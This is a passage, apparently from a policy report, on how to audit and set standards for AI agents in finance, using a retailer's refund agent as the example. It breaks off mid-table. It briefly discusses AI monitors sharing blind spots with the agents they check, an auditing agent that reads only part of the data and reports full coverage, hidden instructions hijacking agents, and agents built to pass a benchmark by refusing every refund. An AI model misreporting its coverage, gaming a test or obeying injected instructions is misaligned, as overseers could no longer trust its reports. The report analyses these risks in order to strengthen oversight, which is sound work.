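The risk function's challenge matters because owners have an incentive to rate their own deployments as low-risk, which reduces the oversight they face. EthicAI, a British assurance provider, raised this problem with the FSB. It also argued that outside assessors are well placed to see the gap between what organisations attest and what their evidence supports, though EthicAI itself sells outside assessments.

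AIUC would consider an outside assessor when a company lacks independence, expertise or access to evidence, when the agent has substantial authority, or when a counterparty asks for one. The refund agent can pay out $1.9 million a month without approval, and the bank wants to rely on the result, so the retailer has good reason to hire an outside assessor. A small shop may have no risk function or internal audit, in which case the assessor would be the only check on the owner. EthicAI warns that few people can do this work well and that smaller institutions may be unable to hire them.

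### An experiment on who pays the auditor

An outside assessor has its own conflict of interest if the retailer chooses and pays it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how much this matters in environmental audits in Gujarat, India.

The law there required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor each year. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

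The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system, and the researchers made four changes for the others:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

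Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old system. The percentages below follow from the paper's estimates across all pollutants.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Assigned auditor, paid from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the legal limit, according to the repeat checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings above the legal limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |

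Auditors under the old system reported about 35 violations for every 100 that the repeat checks found, compared with about 86 under the new system. The old system's auditors also reported 73% of their readings for particulates, an air pollutant, as just below the limit, while only 19% of the readings from the repeat checks fell in that range.

Audit firms that worked under both systems were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at the plants assigned to them, so the change can't be explained by better auditors joining the new scheme.

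The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. A separate part of the project raised government inspections from roughly two to four a year, but preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), which reports these results, suggests that the threat of a penalty was still too remote from the inspection to have much effect.

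### Would this work for AI agents?

The retailer's assessor has much the same incentive as the auditors in Gujarat, since it could lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. Auditors under AIUC-1 have this incentive too, because the company seeking a certificate picks its auditor from an accredited list.

But the size of the effect may not carry over. The Gujarat audit market was unusually bad. Audits cost less than the measurements they required, and the regulator barely used the reports. A large accounting firm has more to lose from a false report than the Gujarat auditors did. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

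Repeat checks also work best when there is a true value to find. A second assessor could again match March's refunds against the payment processor's record and should get the same answer. Whether a control is suitably designed is more a matter of judgment, so it would be hard to cut an assessor's pay for getting it wrong.

The researchers tested their changes as one package, so the experiment can't establish which mattered most. Reported pollution did jump when pay for accuracy began, but that comparison wasn't randomised. Copying only the flat fee could achieve very little if the retailer still chose its assessor.

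Somebody would also have to run the pool, perhaps the retailer's bank. The bank could charge the same fee to every merchant that uses a refund agent, assign the assessors at random and have a second assessor repeat one assessment in five.

### Grading independence

Changing who pays the assessor won't help if the assessor's software misses the same problems as the agent, or if the retailer can rewrite the records. Professional codes mostly treat independence as a yes-or-no question about people and money. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading independence from 0 to 3 on three scales. In the paper, "substrate" means the technical parts an AI system depends on, including its model, tools, safety filters and hosting.

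| Grade | Principal (P): who controls the auditor? | Substrate (S): what do the auditor and the agent share? | Evidence (E): who could have altered the records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work. | The same model, prompts, filters, tools and hosting | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, filters or hosting, with a different model version | The operator or provider, but not the agent |
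| 2 | A separate organisation that the company pays | At most a cloud service | Nobody could alter a record unnoticed after an outside witness has its fingerprint, but the provider could invent one beforehand. |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No trained component, and the auditor has its own route to the data | Only someone who compromised the secure hardware that produced the records |

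The overall grade is the lowest of the three:

g = min(P, S, E)

The grade is the lowest of the three scores because someone who wants an undeserved clean report needs only one weak point. For example, a regulator's auditor who ran the retailer's own model on the agent's account of events would get a 3 and two 0s, so the grade would be 0. If a vendor won't disclose which model it uses, S can't exceed 1.

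The table applies the grades to several ways of checking the refund agent.

| Check | P | S | E | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes a monthly report on its own refunds. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Internal audit has a second agent on the same model and tools read the provider's logs. | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| An outside firm, which the retailer pays, matches the records with simple software and its own data connection. | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
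| The same firm does this after the retailer starts signing its records and lodging their fingerprints with an outside witness. | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| The bank appoints and pays the firm, with the same signed records. | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The third check gets only a 1 because E depends on the weakest record needed for the conclusion. The retailer can't rewrite the payment processor's record, but it keeps the warehouse's record of returns and could add returns later. Lodging daily fingerprints would expose such changes, but not a false return that an employee recorded on the day.

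Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest a minimum of 2 on every scale for high-risk uses, but call their thresholds provisional. They want every report to include all three numbers because the overall grade leaves out a lot of information.

### What the model implies

The paper also calculates how often different audits would detect faults that an agent had missed. Its example is an agent that checks purchase invoices. If the records are good enough to show the fault, the formula is

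chance of detection = chance that the auditor reports what it finds × chance that a second reviewer catches the fault

An audit has no chance of detecting a fault that the records can't show. Suppose the agent and the auditor's AI each miss 10% of faults, and 90% of those misses have a shared cause. The auditor's AI would then catch only 9.9% of the faults the agent missed. If an internal team ran the audit and reported 60% of what it found, that figure would fall to 5.9%. An outside firm with a very different substrate would detect at least 77.3% of each type of fault in the example.

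None of these figures comes from a real audit. The authors chose the inputs and warn against quoting the results as expected detection rates. Other plausible inputs would change the 5.9% figure to anywhere from 2.0% to 15.7%. Whatever the inputs, it follows logically that if an operator can rewrite a log without leaving a trace, even the most independent auditor can't detect the change from that log.

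In the calculations, an internal team with a different model and secure records also does better (51.6% in the worst case) than an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family (8.9%). But the calculations assume that an outside firm reports 90% of what it finds, even though the company being audited pays it. The Gujarat auditors, who were also paid by the companies they audited, reported only about 35% as many violations as the repeat checks found. Using 35% instead of 90% lowers the 77.3% to about 30%. The comparison is rough because some of those auditors probably never took the readings, so the 35% reflects failures to look as well as failures to report.

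### Agents that audit agents

Simple software can already match all 10,000 refunds, but it can't judge whether a photograph shows a broken kettle. A person can, but only for perhaps 60 refunds. An auditing agent could do it for every refund, which would remove the uncertainty from sampling.

This helps much less if the auditing agent makes the same mistakes as the refund agent. Suppose 100 of March's refunds relied on forged receipts that fool the refund agent's model. An auditing agent built on the same model might examine all 10,000 refunds and accept every forgery. A person able to recognise the forgeries would have a 45% chance of finding at least one by checking 60 refunds at random. A hidden instruction that hijacks the refund agent could also deceive an auditing agent from the same model family.

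Adding more AI reviewers helps only up to a point. If each pair of reviewers has a correlation of ρ between their mistakes, n reviewers are worth

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this to Kohli's 2026 study *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which found that nine AI judges from seven model families carried roughly two independent votes. That implies a correlation of about 0.44, at which even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.3 independent ones. The judges in that study scored generated text, so the correlation between auditing agents could be higher or lower.

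Using a different vendor's model therefore helps, but doesn't make the auditor fully independent. Even people working separately can make errors that coincide. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programs written independently from one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. The retailer's assessor should use fixed rules to check whatever such rules can settle, such as amounts and cards, and use the auditing agent only for questions that need judgment. Under the protocol, a named person must still sign the opinion and have the authority to withhold it.

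An auditing agent can also read only part of the data without anyone noticing. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a verification company that had to exclude 82 of 3,413 web addresses because its software might have read only part of each page. In 74 cases the software had stopped exactly at its size limit. An auditing agent could stop after 8,000 refunds and report as if it had read all 10,000. Each record should therefore state what it covers, what it excludes and whether the agent finished reading.

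The assessor should also publish the auditing agent's false alarm rate alongside its catch rate. Large audit firms need to evaluate their automated tools better too. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the UK's audit regulator found that none of the six largest firms formally monitored how these tools affected audit quality.

### Should the evidence travel?

The retailer could send its records to the assessor or let the assessor read them on site. Sending a copy lets a second assessor repeat the work later, but the records contain customers' names, addresses and purchases, and the retailer decides what goes into the copy. An assessor on site can query the live systems, look at the approval screen and ask for records that nobody prepared in advance, but the bank then has to trust the assessor's description of what was there. As a compromise, the assessor could read the records on site and take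 away only their fingerprints, which would let a later assessor confirm that the records hadn't changed.

The retailer's assessor should also choose the test dates and request records without notice. In Gujarat, auditors scheduled their visits in advance, which gave plants a chance to run their cleaning equipment on the day.

Some of the evidence belongs to the agent's vendor, which may refuse to show every customer the agent's instructions or test results. The FSB's draft discussed pooled audits, in which several customers rely on one examination of a shared supplier. The retailer would still need its own assessor to check the payment limit, because that limit is in the retailer's own system.

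Signed and witnessed records also have the drawback of preserving personal data for longer, so Ghanem and Al-Bander would use this protection only for the records that the opinion depends on.

### Rules for AI auditors

California has started to regulate who may audit AI. In September 2026 it passed two laws, one of which, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. The bill's author said industry can't "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

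From January 2029, auditors must register before they sell or conduct a covered audit in the state, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. They can't evaluate their own earlier work, or take on an audit if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They must keep their reports for at least ten years. The second law, SB 813, adds a voluntary tier of state-approved verification organisations. An executive order has since brought some deadlines forward by about a year. It also raises the possibility of placing these organisations on site at companies that develop the most advanced AI.

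Neither law requires a company that develops or deploys AI to get an audit. The registration rule covers only audits of controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so an assessment of the $200 limit for the retailer's bank would probably fall outside it. The independence rules that Mondaq describes concern people, money and past work, so they would do little about an auditor whose software runs on the same model as the agent.

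According to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, California's SB 1119 requires operators of companion chatbots, a very different product from a refund agent, to have independent child safety audits.

### When everyone uses the same assessor

AIUC warned the FSB that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". This applies to AIUC too, since it runs the recurring tests behind every AIUC-1 certificate. Suppose the bank holds clean reports on 200 retailers, all from one assessor whose tests never spread a refund over several days. Every retailer whose limit resets at midnight would pass. The reports would give the bank no evidence about this fault, though it might count them as 200 separate pieces of evidence. The bank could reduce the risk by accepting reports from several assessors and occasionally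 paying one to repeat another's work with its own test cases.

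## Why is there still no generally accepted standard?

Agreement or money could remove some of the obstacles to a standard, such as the lack of a shared vocabulary. Others are inherent in the subject, such as vendors updating their models, which no agreement between banks will stop.

### Vocabulary, schemas and assessors

Hsu and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the lack of a shared language, which is a real problem. GFMA (2026), a trade association for large banks and other capital market firms, told the FSB that AI rules within some regions already differ even in basic definitions. MRV Associates told the FSB that "human-in-the-loop" needs a definition that excludes approval by reflex.

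A lack of definitions doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, because publishing some hasn't helped much. A US financial industry council published an AI lexicon in February 2026, and both AIUC and Hsu have proposed definitions for agents, but banks still lack a strong reason to give up their own terms.

Vendors use competing schemas, or formats for describing controls, which mostly adds cost. GFMA reports that the major model providers each have their own guardrails, audit logs and control interfaces, so a firm that uses several may have to build separate monitoring for each. An assessor who matched refunds at 200 retailers would have to translate many different logs, which is tedious but feasible with enough money. Vendors may have little reason to make this easier, because customers who can't move their controls to another vendor are less likely to leave.

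Nobody has settled who may assess agents either. Hsu and colleagues leave assessors' qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules to a later phase of their programme, and EthicAI says that few people can do the work. But an organisation that sets a standard can also accredit people to assess against it, as AIUC has done with auditors. The shortage of assessors would probably slow a standard's adoption more than it would prevent one from being created.

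### Does somebody have to require it?

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) sets security rules for businesses that handle card data. In the early 2000s the card networks ran separate security programmes, so a shop that accepted cards from several networks could face several sets of rules. The networks published a common standard in December 2004, and in 2006 five of them founded a council to maintain it. The networks required compliance in their contracts with banks, which passed the requirement on to shops. A shop that ignored the standard risked penalties or losing the ability to accept cards.

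SOC 2 spread because customers asked for it. From the early 1990s, US auditors used a standard called SAS 70 to report on those controls at service providers that affected customers' financial statements. As companies moved more data to outside providers, customers began to treat SAS 70 reports as proof of security, which was not their purpose. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants introduced SOC 2 around 2011 to meet that demand. No general law required a report, but a software company without one could lose large customers.

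In both cases, somebody could refuse to do business with a company that had no evidence. Acceptance did not depend on a study proving that compliant firms lost less money. The histories therefore help explain how a standard becomes accepted, but not whether it works. Both were also picked in hindsight because they succeeded, so they can't show that a powerful customer is always enough to get a standard accepted.

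Nobody yet plays this role for agents. MLCommons told the FSB that transparency and certification efforts remain small because start-up costs are high and recognition by regulators is uncertain. MLCommons builds benchmarks, so it would gain from that recognition. It also reports that the US banking agencies, which left agents out of their model risk guidance, intend to request information on AI risk management. NIST's January 2026 request for information likewise gathered views and set no requirements.

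Insurers might act sooner. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity, as its main precedent. The report, led by AIUC with contributors from insurers, universities and AI companies, recommends that insurers consider which standards a customer has passed an audit against, and possibly make some of them a condition of cover. AIUC would benefit directly, since it has both a standard and an insurance business.

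### Can a standard keep up?

Trout and colleagues write that the length of tasks agents can complete without help is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold between yearly audits. GFMA argues that rigid, technology-specific expectations would quickly become obsolete.

This is a good objection to a standard that names particular attacks or sets a pass mark for a model's behaviour. It is much weaker against a rule that the payment system must reject unapproved refunds above a limit, because that rule makes sense whichever model requests the refund. To handle both kinds of rule, RGP, a consulting firm, suggested that the FSB keep lasting principles in the main text, put technology-specific guidance in annexes that it can revise separately, and review the document on a stated schedule.

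Local configuration is harder to standardise. A standard can require a refund limit, but $200 would be too high for a stationery shop and too low for a furniture shop. SOC 2 deals with this by letting each provider choose its own controls, which makes reports harder to compare.

### Realistic tests or comparable ones?

Hsu and colleagues describe a conflict between realism and comparability that better cooperation can't remove. Tests in a firm's own environment are the most realistic, but their results are hard to compare with another firm's. A shared test environment makes results comparable but leaves out much of what is specific to each firm.

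Suppose a bank tests the agents of two retailers, one selling kettles and the other selling phones.

| | Errors in the retailer's own environment | Errors in a shared test |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle retailer's agent | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Phone retailer's agent | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The kettle retailer's agent makes fewer mistakes at work because kettle returns are simple, but the phone retailer's agent does better when both are tested on the same cases. A bank that wants to predict its losses needs the results from each retailer's environment, while a retailer choosing between the two agents would learn more from the shared test. More money could pay for both tests, but no single test would serve both purposes, so Hsu and colleagues would report the two results separately.

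### Which controls prevent losses?

A standard also has to specify how well a control must work. It might require reviewers to catch 80% or 90% of planted errors, but nobody has the records to show how much money the extra ten points would save. For the same reason, the retailer would have to guess whether paying for a link to the warehouse's records or for a second reviewer would prevent more losses. Hsu and colleagues say it is an open question which of their own measures best predict real incidents.

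Insurers could supply such records, because they see both a customer's controls and its claims. But Trout and colleagues report that most agent risk falls under cyber, professional and general liability policies that don't mention it or include it in the premium. If the refund agent caused a large loss, the insurer might record a professional liability claim without noting that an agent was involved.

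Insurers may also be too optimistic about their customers. In one survey the report cites, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one in five businesses had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The surveys had different respondents and questions, so the gap between their results is only suggestive.

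Incident reporting for agents currently consists mostly of reports on individual incidents, such as OpenAI's report of its agent's access to the Medicare portal. These can show how a control failed, but not how many similar agents had the same control and caused no trouble. A report that an agent paid a wrong refund is nearly useless for setting a threshold unless it also includes the agent's controls and error rate, such as a $200 limit, no warehouse check, and 60 wrong refunds out of 9,500.

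Several groups want better records:

- Trout and colleagues propose a shared insurance database, mandatory disclosure of severe incidents, and anonymous voluntary reporting at NIST, modelled on NASA's system for aviation.
- RGP wants institutions to report incidents and near misses to the FSB, so that it can base future revisions on evidence.
- GFMA wants clearer categories for AI incidents that fit existing cyber reporting, so that firms don't have to report the same event twice.

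### What cyber insurance data can show

Cyber insurance is further ahead, and its studies show both what such records can offer and how easily they can mislead. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023, matched companies' answers to a security questionnaire with US claims data from November 2020 to November 2021. The data included incidents that companies reported to insurers but that caused no insured loss. For each control, the study calculated

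signal strength = chance of an incident without the control / chance of an incident with it

A ratio of 2 means that companies without the control were twice as likely to have an incident.

| Control | Signal strength | Companies that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings (hardening) | 5.58 | 96% |
| Management of administrator rights on individual computers | 2.92 | 35% |
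| A target of fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Phishing tests at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |

The highest ratio may be one of the least certain, because only 4% of companies lacked hardening, which would be 40 in a sample of 1,000. If 1% of the other 960 had an incident, two incidents among the 40 would give a ratio of 5, while one would give 2.5 and three would give 7.5. The table has no margins of error, so readers can't tell how much each ratio depends on a few companies.

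Requiring multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, had a ratio of 1.25 for remote access but 0.85 for administrators' accounts. Taken literally, the second ratio means that companies requiring it for administrators were about 18% more likely to have an incident. The requirement almost certainly didn't cause the incidents. Companies that attackers often target may have been more likely to adopt it.

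Companies in the study with all three multifactor controls did better, with a ratio of 1.44. Marsh McLennan concludes that the controls work well only when a company applies them broadly. That may be right, but companies that apply one control thoroughly are probably careful about others too. The result may therefore reflect a selection effect, a difference between the groups that existed before the control did anything.

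The study analysed each control separately, so readers can't use the ratios to tell these influences apart, and they can't multiply the ratios together. The companies also described their own controls, and a weak answer could have left them without insurance cover. Marsh McLennan sells insurance broking and risk advice, so it has an interest in showing that its questionnaire is useful.

According to Marsh McLennan's follow-up, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), organisations that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event. Rehearsals mainly help after attackers get in, so it is odd that they would keep attackers out. Marsh McLennan suggests that planning encourages better habits and stronger controls. Another possible explanation is that well-run organisations both hold rehearsals and have fewer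 breaches.

The follow-up also found that each 25% increase in the deployment of software that detects attacks on workstations and laptops was associated with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. This steady pattern is somewhat better evidence that the software helps, though careful companies would also protect more of their computers.

### Does a certificate reduce claims?

Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme, certifies that an organisation has five basic kinds of technical control. NCSC, the UK's cyber security agency, reports that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. The figure comes from the provider of the free insurance included with the certificate. According to CyberSmart (2024), an earlier figure of 80% came from comparing certified organisations with uncertified holders of the same policy.

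Comparing organisations with the same policy is fairer, but they still differ in other ways. The Record, a cyber security news site, reported that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024. The government's evaluation, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never had one. The current and former holders rated their concern about a cyber attack at 5.8 out of 10, and the other organisations rated theirs at 3.7. Pye Tait attributes the difference to greater awareness of risk, and says scheme users may be "more predisposed to being cyber secure".

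Selection alone could produce a large difference in claim rates. Suppose careful organisations have a 1% chance of a claim each year and careless ones have a 10% chance, whether or not they hold a certificate. If 95% of certified organisations are careful, but only 20% of the others are, the claim rate is 1.45% for certified organisations and 8.2% for the others. Certified organisations would be 82% less likely to claim even though the certificate had no effect.

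Technical tests avoid this problem. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 study in which the scheme's controls mitigated 99% of the internet-originating vulnerabilities examined, while none were mitigated without them. This is good evidence that the controls can block common attacks, but the study doesn't measure how many attacks a typical organisation would face or how much money the controls would save it.

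### How much data would agents need?

The best way to remove selection effects is to assign a control at random. The retailer could check the warehouse's records before paying a random half of its small refunds, and pay the other half as it does now. If the check cut unmatched refunds from 0.6% to 0.3%, the retailer would need about 15,600 refunds to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It pays 9,500 small refunds a month, so the experiment would take less than two months.

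Showing that a control prevents rare disasters takes far more data. If 2% of deployments had a serious loss each year and a control cut this to 1%, detecting the difference with the same confidence would take about 4,600 deployments, half of them with the control, watched for a year. No single retailer could do this, and many of the agents would have new models before the year ended. Serious losses are also unlikely to be independent. Three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one faulty update could cause hundreds of losses at once.

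The report proposes setting insurance prices using performance tests instead of historical losses. This would be faster, but somebody would still have to show that agents with better scores cause fewer losses. Until that is shown, detailed accounts of failures can help. The report's example is the Closed Claims Project, which pooled medical malpractice claims and used them to develop safety practices that helped reduce deaths.

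### Which obstacle matters most?

The main reason is probably that nobody requires a standard. PCI DSS and SOC 2 both spread despite changing technology and large differences between firms. If the card networks required evidence about refund agents, vendors would have a reason to agree on formats, and accounting firms would have a reason to train assessors.

The lack of outcome data is the second most important obstacle. A standard can be accepted without such data, but it may then require expensive controls that prevent few losses. The two obstacles are connected, because a regulator may hesitate to require something that nobody has shown to work. Even if both were solved, realistic tests would still conflict with comparable ones, though this limits how useful a standard can be more than whether one can exist. This ranking relies heavily on two historical cases, so a good standard that failed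 despite a powerful sponsor would be a reason to revise it.

### What the parties asked for

FSB (2026) lists more than 120 responses to its consultation on AI in finance. The submissions below show the main positions on evidence and standards.

| Party | What it asked for | Its interest |
|---|---|---|
| GFMA | Flexible guidance based on principles, with firms deciding how to assess which uses are material | Its members would have to comply. |
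| AIUC | A documented conclusion on each material or high-risk deployment, without prescribing a certificate | It sells certification and insurance. |
| EthicAI | Assurance for each use, with conclusions tied to evidence and comparable across institutions | It sells assessments. |
| RGP | A non-prescriptive approach, but with templates and minimum documentation | Consulting firms can sell help with both. |
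| MLCommons | Shared conventions for describing deployments, and standard evaluations | It builds benchmarks and sponsors the Profile. |

The American Bankers Association and the Institute of International Finance also generally support a non-prescriptive approach, according to GRIP's *Industry bodies broadly approve of FSB responsible AI adoption proposals*.

The positions are closer than they look. GFMA agrees that institutions should judge human oversight by whether it works in practice, and wants vendors to provide standardised documents where appropriate. AIUC would let institutions choose their own certification framework and form of evidence. The main disagreement is over who decides when evidence is sufficient. GFMA would leave most of that decision to the firm, while MLCommons wants evidence that outsiders can compare.

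Each party's proposal suits its business. The proposal could still be right, but this is a reason to ask for evidence, especially for claims about costs. GFMA warns that prescriptive rules would be a burden, and MLCommons says the absence of shared benchmarks slows adoption, but neither submission measures the cost.

### Would a single benchmark do harm?

If banks accepted one benchmark, firms would build their agents to pass it. Whether this is harmful depends on what the benchmark measures. If it tests a retailer's payment limit, the retailer ends up with a limit that works. But if it counts only wrong payments, the easiest way to pass is to pay fewer people. An agent that refused every refund would meet both of the retailer's floors, so the benchmark would also have to count customers whom the agent wrongly refused.

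Firms could also learn the test cases, so Hsu and colleagues would use a hidden set of scenarios that changes over time. The retailer has to know that refunds on an order must stay below the limit, but not whether the tester will spread the requests over three days or three weeks. But a firm that fails a hidden test may find it hard to challenge the result, and somebody has to keep writing new cases.

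Shared blind spots are harder to avoid. MSP Advisory warned the FSB about "correlated control failure", in which institutions' controls fail together because they rely on common models. A single benchmark could have a similar effect if every firm strengthened the controls the benchmark tested and neglected the rest. Extra test cases would help, as they would with reliance on a single assessor, but their results would be harder to compare.

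Firms can design an agent to pass a test even without a common benchmark. For example, a retailer that chooses its own criteria can pick the ones its agent already meets.

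## What would a benchmark for deployment controls have to contain?

A good benchmark would lead two competent assessors, examining the refund agent separately, to the same verdict for the same reasons. The table lists nine parts the benchmark would need and what could happen at the retailer without each one.

| Part | Minimum content | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded claim | The deployment, period, permitted and prohibited actions, controls and exclusions | The retailer dismisses every bad finding as outside the claim. |
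| Control objectives by type of action | An objective for each kind of action the agent can take | The assessor tests refunds and ignores the agent's emails. |
| Minimum evidence | Separate requirements for design, implementation and operation | A signed policy passes as proof that the limit works. |
| Floors | Pass-or-fail conditions, fixed before testing | Thousands of correct refunds hide a prohibited one. |
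| Test and sampling rules | The types and number of cases, the scoring and the margin of error | One assessor runs 20 tests, another runs 2,000, and both report no failures. |
| Rules for missing evidence | The conditions under which the assessor must withhold a verdict | A month with a lost log looks like a clean month. |
| Independence requirements | Who may test the agent, and who may write the records | The agent's owner settles the doubtful cases. |
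| Expiry and retest triggers | An end date, and the changes that end the conclusion sooner | In September, the bank relies on tests of a model that the vendor replaced in May. |
| Report format | A separate result for each question and each floor | A single grade hides which control failed. |

### An objective for each type of action

A benchmark could set an objective for each type of action, though it could not list the right controls for every agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) similarly starts from what a deployment does and lists the evidence to demand. The table applies that list to refunds, with the retailer's objectives in the middle column.

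| If the agent | Objective at the retailer | Evidence to demand |
|---|---|---|
| Does things that nobody can undo | Each refund goes out only once. | The rate of duplicate payments when testers cause timeouts and restarts |
| Reads untrusted material | A customer's message can't give the agent more authority. | The share of attacks that succeed and of ordinary tasks the agent completes, with the same permissions |
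| Keeps a long-lived memory | A false case note stops affecting refunds once staff withdraw it. | The share of withdrawn notes that no longer affect decisions |
| Relies on another model to judge its work | The judge rejects wrong refunds. | The share of the agent's own errors that the judge accepts |
| Needs human approval | Employees catch wrong refunds. | The number of reviews and the errors that remain after them |

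The permissions have to be the same in the second row because otherwise a vendor could make attacks fail by removing tools the agent needs for its work. An agent needs every row that describes it. The refund agent pays out money, reads customers' messages and asks for approval, so it needs at least three.

### Minimum evidence for the auditor's three questions

| Question | Minimum evidence | Not enough by itself |
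|---|---|---|
| Is the control suitably designed? | A chain from the risk to the control, and a review of how the agent could get around it | A policy that states the limit |
| Is it implemented? | The live setting, and a refused test request made with the agent's own credentials | A saved configuration file |
| Is it operating effectively? | An independent record of the whole period, matched against the agent's log, and the history of setting changes | A clean test on one day |

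The assessor would answer each question separately, so a faultless design couldn't make up for missing payment records.

### Floors, test results and missing records

Floors matter particularly for refunds. In a reliability tracker from Princeton, the newest models have much lower overall violation rates, but wrong charges and refunds are still the most common violation.

Assessors should compare each threshold with the upper bound on the failure rate. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a rival proposal, illustrates this with an invented refund agent. Testers forced 25 refund requests above the agent's limit, and none went through. The failure rate could still have been as high as 13.7%, above the 10% threshold, so the claim stayed unresolved. Engineers then added a check outside the model. In a retest, none of 60 forced requests went through, so the bound fell to 6.0% and the claim passed. These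 bounds are slightly higher than those from the earlier formula for clean runs because R-BED uses a two-sided interval.

Srivastava applies a 10% threshold only to a restricted pilot with human approval, and says a general release would need a much lower one.

Testers can also estimate how much a control contributes by running the same attacks with it switched off in a test environment. In another invented example from R-BED, 12 of 40 attempts cause harm without the control and 1 of 80 does with it, so the observed rate falls by 96%. A cautious comparison uses the lower bound on the harm rate without the control and the upper bound with it, which supports a reduction of only 59%. The benchmark should require both figures, because a vendor would prefer to quote the first.

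The benchmark could handle missing records by adopting Zhao's three verdicts (supported, contradicted and undecidable), but it would also need to connect them to a decision about deployment. Under R-BED, an institution can't fully deploy an agent while a claim about a serious consequence is unresolved. This rule gives the retailer a reason to keep good records.

Small gaps in those records can add up. *DEMM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether an agent's records are enough to answer a given question about its governance, warns that an audit can look complete even when one missing approval leaves the question open. Suppose an assessor needs four records for each large refund, and each record has an independent 99% chance of existing. All four would exist for about 96% of large refunds, so about 20 of the 500 would be undecidable.

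### The Agent Reliability Profile's three levels

The Agent Reliability Profile seems to be the most developed proposal for such a benchmark. It is still a working draft, and Hsu and colleagues report no results from real deployments. They say the next step is to compile Profiles for real agents.

A Profile has the same structure at every level. The levels differ in how much testing supports it and who did the testing.

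| Level | What happens | Evidence for the $200 limit | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Asserted | The institution compiles its documents and settings, and a named owner signs the result. | The policy and the payment system's setting both give $200. | Whether the limit works |
| 2 Validated | The institution tests the agent in its own environment. | The retailer's staff request $201, and the system refuses. | Whether an outsider would find the same |
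| 3 Verified | A qualified independent assessor runs the tests in that environment. | The assessor makes the request, and the system refuses. | How the agent compares with those at other firms |

The levels grade the evidence rather than the controls. A retailer could reach Level 3 by having an assessor confirm that its payment system enforces a $20,000 limit.

They also leave open much of the question of operating effectiveness. Levels 2 and 3 rest mainly on test scenarios, and Hsu and colleagues describe a Profile as evidence about a configuration at a point in time. A benchmark would have to add a check of live records from the whole period under review, as a SOC 2 Type 2 examination does.

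An institution can reach different levels on the four axes of its claim, which are the autonomy tier (T), operational design domain (O), action classes (A) and control envelope (C). The headline level is the lowest of the four:

L_headline = min(L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C)

Suppose the retailer has only documents to support its agent's tier. It has tested the domain and the controls itself, and an outside assessor has tested the action classes. Its levels are (1, 2, 3, 2), so its headline level is 1. More outside testing of the action classes would not raise the headline level. To raise it, the retailer would have to test how the agent hands large refunds to employees, because the agent's tier depends on that.

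This rule stops a firm from using the level of its best axis as its headline. It also discards information, since (1, 3, 3, 3) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have the same headline level, so the draft shows all four levels as well.

### Why comparability is a separate flag

An independent assessor compares agents at different firms by running them in a shared environment with the same tools, data and scoring, and a hidden set of scenarios that changes over time. An agent that completes these tests gets a comparability flag, which does not affect the headline level because the shared environment provides no additional assurance about how the agent behaves in production.

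If the flag were Level 4, a retailer could reach the top of the scale with an agent that did well in a simulated shop, even if the retailer's own payment system had no limit. Because the flag is separate, the bank can see both the agent's result in the simulated shop and the missing limit.

According to Hsu and colleagues, the shared test also needs more work to define which parts of a deployment it should include. If the retailer's agent runs with the simulated shop's payment tool, the test can't cover the retailer's $200 limit. But if the retailer brings its own payment system, the test environment is no longer the same for everyone. Hsu and colleagues still see value in shared tests for banks that can't afford to evaluate agents themselves.

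### The programme and where it could stop

Hsu and colleagues plan five phases.

| Phase | What would count as success | Where it could stop or change course |
|---|---|---|
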